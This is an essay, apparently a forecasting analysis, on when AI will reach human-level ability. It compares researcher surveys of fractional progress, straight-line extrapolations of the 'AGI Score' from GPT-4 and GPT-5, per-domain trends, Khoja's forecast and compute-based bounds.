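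AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI is human-level AI) applies the formula to all the answers and finds a median of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% in 2012 gives the same figure, since 400 years in total, minus the 20 already covered and the 8 between 2012 and 2020, leaves 372.

The median is the right summary only if human-level AI arrives when the middle subfield reaches human level. If every subfield must reach it, as a score of 100% on the AGI Score requires every domain, the date depends on the slowest subfield, which would take almost 4,000 years.

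### The same question in 2016

AI Impacts included a similar question in its 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Each respondent estimated how far their area had come since they started working in it. AI Impacts excluded four of the 111 answers because they put an area at or beyond human level. The median implied time to human level was 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey, but it depended heavily on how long respondents had worked in their area.

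| Time in the area | Responses | Median years remaining from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |

Hanson asked only people with about twenty years' experience, so experience explains part of the gap between the surveys. His respondents also worked in areas, such as knowledge representation, that no one named in 2016, which may explain some of the rest.

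Experience may matter partly because progress sped up. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), 67% of respondents said progress was faster in the second half of their career, and only 10% said it was faster in the first half. Someone who started in 2011 had seen mostly the fast years, while a veteran's average included the slow ones. Newcomers may also overrate recent advances.

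People may also choose a similar fraction whatever period they have in mind. Suppose one researcher has spent 6 years in an area, the median career length in the survey, and says the area has covered 13% of the distance in that time. Another has spent 20 years and says 12%. By our calculation, the formula gives 36 years from 2020 for the first and 143 for the second, very close to the medians for all respondents and for the veterans, respectively. If many respondents answered like this, the formula mostly converted the length of their careers into a date.

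The direct forecasts from the same survey fit this explanation. Grace and colleagues found that seniority didn't predict when researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task. They counted seniority from the start of a doctorate, not from entry into an area, and only eight people are in the 20-year group. Still, it seems unlikely that the veterans believed human-level AI was more than a century further away than newcomers did.

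The median direct answer was 40 years from 2016, or 2056, the same year the fractions give. The match is only limited confirmation, because both figures come from the same pool of researchers and it depends on which direct forecast we use. Averaging everyone's probabilities gives 45 years, and the question about automating all occupations gives 122.

### How the extrapolations have fared

Extrapolation fails most clearly for language. The answers of 20% in 2013 and 10% in 2016 imply human-level ability in 2093 and 2196, respectively. By August 2025, GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing on the AGI Score. That test doesn't cover everything researchers mean by language, but the extrapolated dates are still far too late. Robotics gives less reason to reject the method, since robots still struggle with household tasks.

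Henry Kautz, who gave the 2016 answer, also reported that progress had accelerated noticeably in the previous five years. Accounting for that wouldn't have improved the projected date enough. If half of his 10% came in those five years, the faster rate still gives 2106 (our calculation).

Direct forecasts of specific achievements did better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's predictions with events and found that the experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, usually by only a little. These were mostly near-term, concrete events, so the record is weaker evidence of how accurate their forecasts for human-level AI are.

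A common objection to waits of several centuries is that the constant rate of progress they assume could not last that long. Computing power grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years that Hanson first asked about. If progress depended on this growth, keeping up the same rate for 372 years would take almost 19 more thousandfold increases, or a factor of about 10^56. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) puts an upper limit of about 10^45 operations on the useful computation in all of evolution, which produced human intelligence. Long before researchers had 10^56 times as much computing power, they would either have built human-level AI or run out of ways to keep the growth going.

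### A straight line through the AGI Score

The AGI Score has a written threshold, and its fractions come from graded tests, not experts' memories. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose 30 points, from 27% to 57%, in about 2.4 years, or 12.5 points a year. At that rate, a model would reach 95% around August 2028 and 100% around January 2029 (our calculation). The formula gives the same date for 95%, because GPT-5 had closed 30 of the 68 points between GPT-4 and 95%, or 44%, and 2.4/0.44 − 2.4 is about three years.

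Two scores can't show whether progress was steady, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index suggests that it wasn't. The best score on that index barely moved from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then rose to 162.5 by June 2026. If the AGI Score also stayed flat for that first year, GPT-5's 30-point gain took less than a year and a half, and the line reaches 95% in mid-2027.

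The date also depends on the grading and the formula. It is September 2029 if GPT-5 should have scored 52%, and November 2027 if it should have scored 62%. The six combinations of weights and means that we applied earlier to both models give dates from October 2027 to May 2031. On the basic line, the leading model reaches about 70% by August 2026, which anyone can test by grading a model from that month.

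### Khoja's forecast

Khoja gives a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028, only a few months after the date from the straight line. Khoja and Hiscott reached this date differently, by going through the missing abilities one at a time and judging what kind of advance each needs.

Their evidence that ordinary engineering can close every gap except memory storage is better for some abilities than for others:

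- **Hearing.** Large companies may simply not have made it a priority, since a startup, Sesame AI, had much better voice models than theirs.
- **Hallucinations.** GPT-5 gave invented answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test called SimpleQA, but Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often.
- **Spatial memory.** Scores on the MindCube test rose from 38.8% for GPT-4o to 59.7% for GPT-5, still below the human average.
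- **Reasoning.** The best models do 15 to 40 points better on Raven's visual puzzles when they get a description in words, so better vision might raise the reasoning score as well.
- **Intuitive physics.** Models still do barely better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to help, but they have no trend to cite.

They think memory storage needs a breakthrough, and they note that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all recently talked about memory or continual learning. This shows that companies are trying to solve this, but not how long they will take.

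A total of 95 requires at least 5 of the 10 points for storage, so Khoja's forecast depends largely on a breakthrough in storage. If he thought the other gaps had an 80% chance of closing by the end of 2028, independently of storage, his 50% would imply about a 63% chance of that breakthrough (our calculation).

Newer models made Khoja more confident, but he doesn't say which gaps they narrowed. Better mathematics wouldn't raise the score, but even partial success with storage would be strong evidence for his dates.

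Traders on a prediction market were more cautious. In December 2025, Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* gave a 30% chance of reaching the same threshold before 2029 and 60% before 2032. The market uses play money and had few traders, so it is weak evidence. Its rules also require somebody to announce a credible score within six months of the model's release, so a model could pass the threshold and not count because nobody graded it in time.

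### One domain at a time

The line through the total assumes that domains can keep adding points as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so these two domains, which supplied 10 of the 30 points gained, can't add any more. The next table extends each domain's own trend to 10 points (our calculation).

| Domain | Gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Points still missing | Date of full marks at the same rate |
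|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 4 | 0 | Reached |
| Mathematics | 6 | 0 | Reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 | August 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 | March 2027 |
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | Around the start of 2028 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 6 | March 2029 |
| Working memory | 2 | 6 | October 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 0 | 6 | Never |
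| Speed | 0 | 7 | Never |

Three domains gained nothing, and they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If each domain continues on its own trend, the others reach full marks in October 2032 and the total stops at 77%, so it never reaches 95%. The line through the total reaches 95% in August 2028, when the separate trends add up to only 73%.

We shouldn't take "never" literally, since researchers may be making progress that the scores don't yet reflect. But the table shows that the August 2028 date depends on sudden gains in domains whose scores haven't yet moved, and the two totals contain no information about when those gains will happen.

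#### Movement in the three domains

Memory retrieval seems to have begun to improve in newer models. Hallucinations accounted for 4 of the 6 points GPT-5 lost there. According to Live Science, Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's internal tests gave 12.2% and 4.2%. Both tests show a large drop, but their rates are too far apart for a grader to tell how many points Astra would earn. The Claude models' results on SimpleQA also suggest that part of the lack of progress was specific to OpenAI, whose models are the only ones with official scores.

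There is less sign of progress in memory storage. The consultancy Forrester thinks Astra meets the firm's definition of AGI. Its report, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, describes how the model wrote its own software libraries while solving unfamiliar puzzles. But "the learning dies with the run", so Astra would probably still fail a test of whether it remembers last weekend's film. Learning within one session is enough for Forrester's definition but not for the AGI Score.

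The published results for Astra count actions rather than measure speed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, but a system can take few actions and still be slow. GPT-5 lost its speed points on tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer. AGI Society also notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

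### Why the last part could be slower

A threshold that requires many abilities is reached only when the last one arrives. GPT-5 has eight unfinished domains. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching full marks by some year, the chance that all eight would do so is 17%. For an even chance of finishing all of them, each would need about 92% (our calculation). A threshold of 95% is more lenient, and advances that help several domains at once would raise the odds, but the total still tends to finish later than a typical domain.

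Developers also tend to solve the easier problems first, and the remaining ones can turn out to be larger than they looked. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that human-level AI seems to get further away as researchers learn what it involves. Its example is self-driving cars, which improved rapidly and then took much longer than many people had predicted. A written list of tasks limits this problem, because a newly discovered difficulty can affect the AGI Score only if it appears in one of the tests. The difficulty could still delay AGI in the ordinary sense.

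### Why it could be faster

One breakthrough can add many points at once. A working method of long-term storage could raise the long-term storage domain from 0 to most of its 10 points in a single release, and better perception might improve vision, working memory, reasoning and speed together. AI may also speed up the research. If the near-doubling in benchmark progress that METR measured since October 2025 applied to the AGI Score, the trend line would reach 95% in spring 2027.

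Scores on a test can rise quickly from almost zero to very high, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and about three months later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. By our calculation, a straight line through these two results reaches 100% in 2029, whereas multiplying by the same factor every three months reaches it in autumn 2026. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* jokingly extended the line on the chart, which would have models saturating the test by the end of the year. Astra passed 60% in September, even with the standard software.

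Scores on other tests have risen quickly too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be hard for AI. But people remember the tests that AI mastered quickly, and a constant growth factor can't project progress in a domain that scores 0, since any multiple of 0 is 0.

### When a share closed improves a forecast

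Erdil argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks it can't do at all. He illustrates how badly it can fail with a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics and image generation.

This suggests that an index's share closed adds information about the date if the threshold is fixed, every domain the threshold requires has started to improve, and there are enough dated scores (at least three) to see whether the rate is steady. The AGI Score meets the first condition but not the other two.

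The forecaster can still extrapolate the domains where AI is improving, such as hearing and vision, and treat the stalled ones separately. For abilities that AI lacks completely, Erdil starts from the human brain. He assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take between the computation AI developers have already used, at most about 10^30 operations, and the evolutionary limit of 10^45. He spreads the probability evenly over the powers of ten in this range. If developers' cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers 3 of the 15 powers, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithms by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true probability should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power.

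The even spread is a guess, so this estimate isn't much more reliable than an expert's opinion. But it can be made for an ability that has no trend, and it doesn't use progress in mathematics as evidence about memory.

The forecast for the total then has an upper limit. Someone who thinks models have a 40% chance of earning at least 5 points for memory storage by the end of 2028 can't consistently give a total score of 95% by then more than a 40% chance, however fast the total has been rising.
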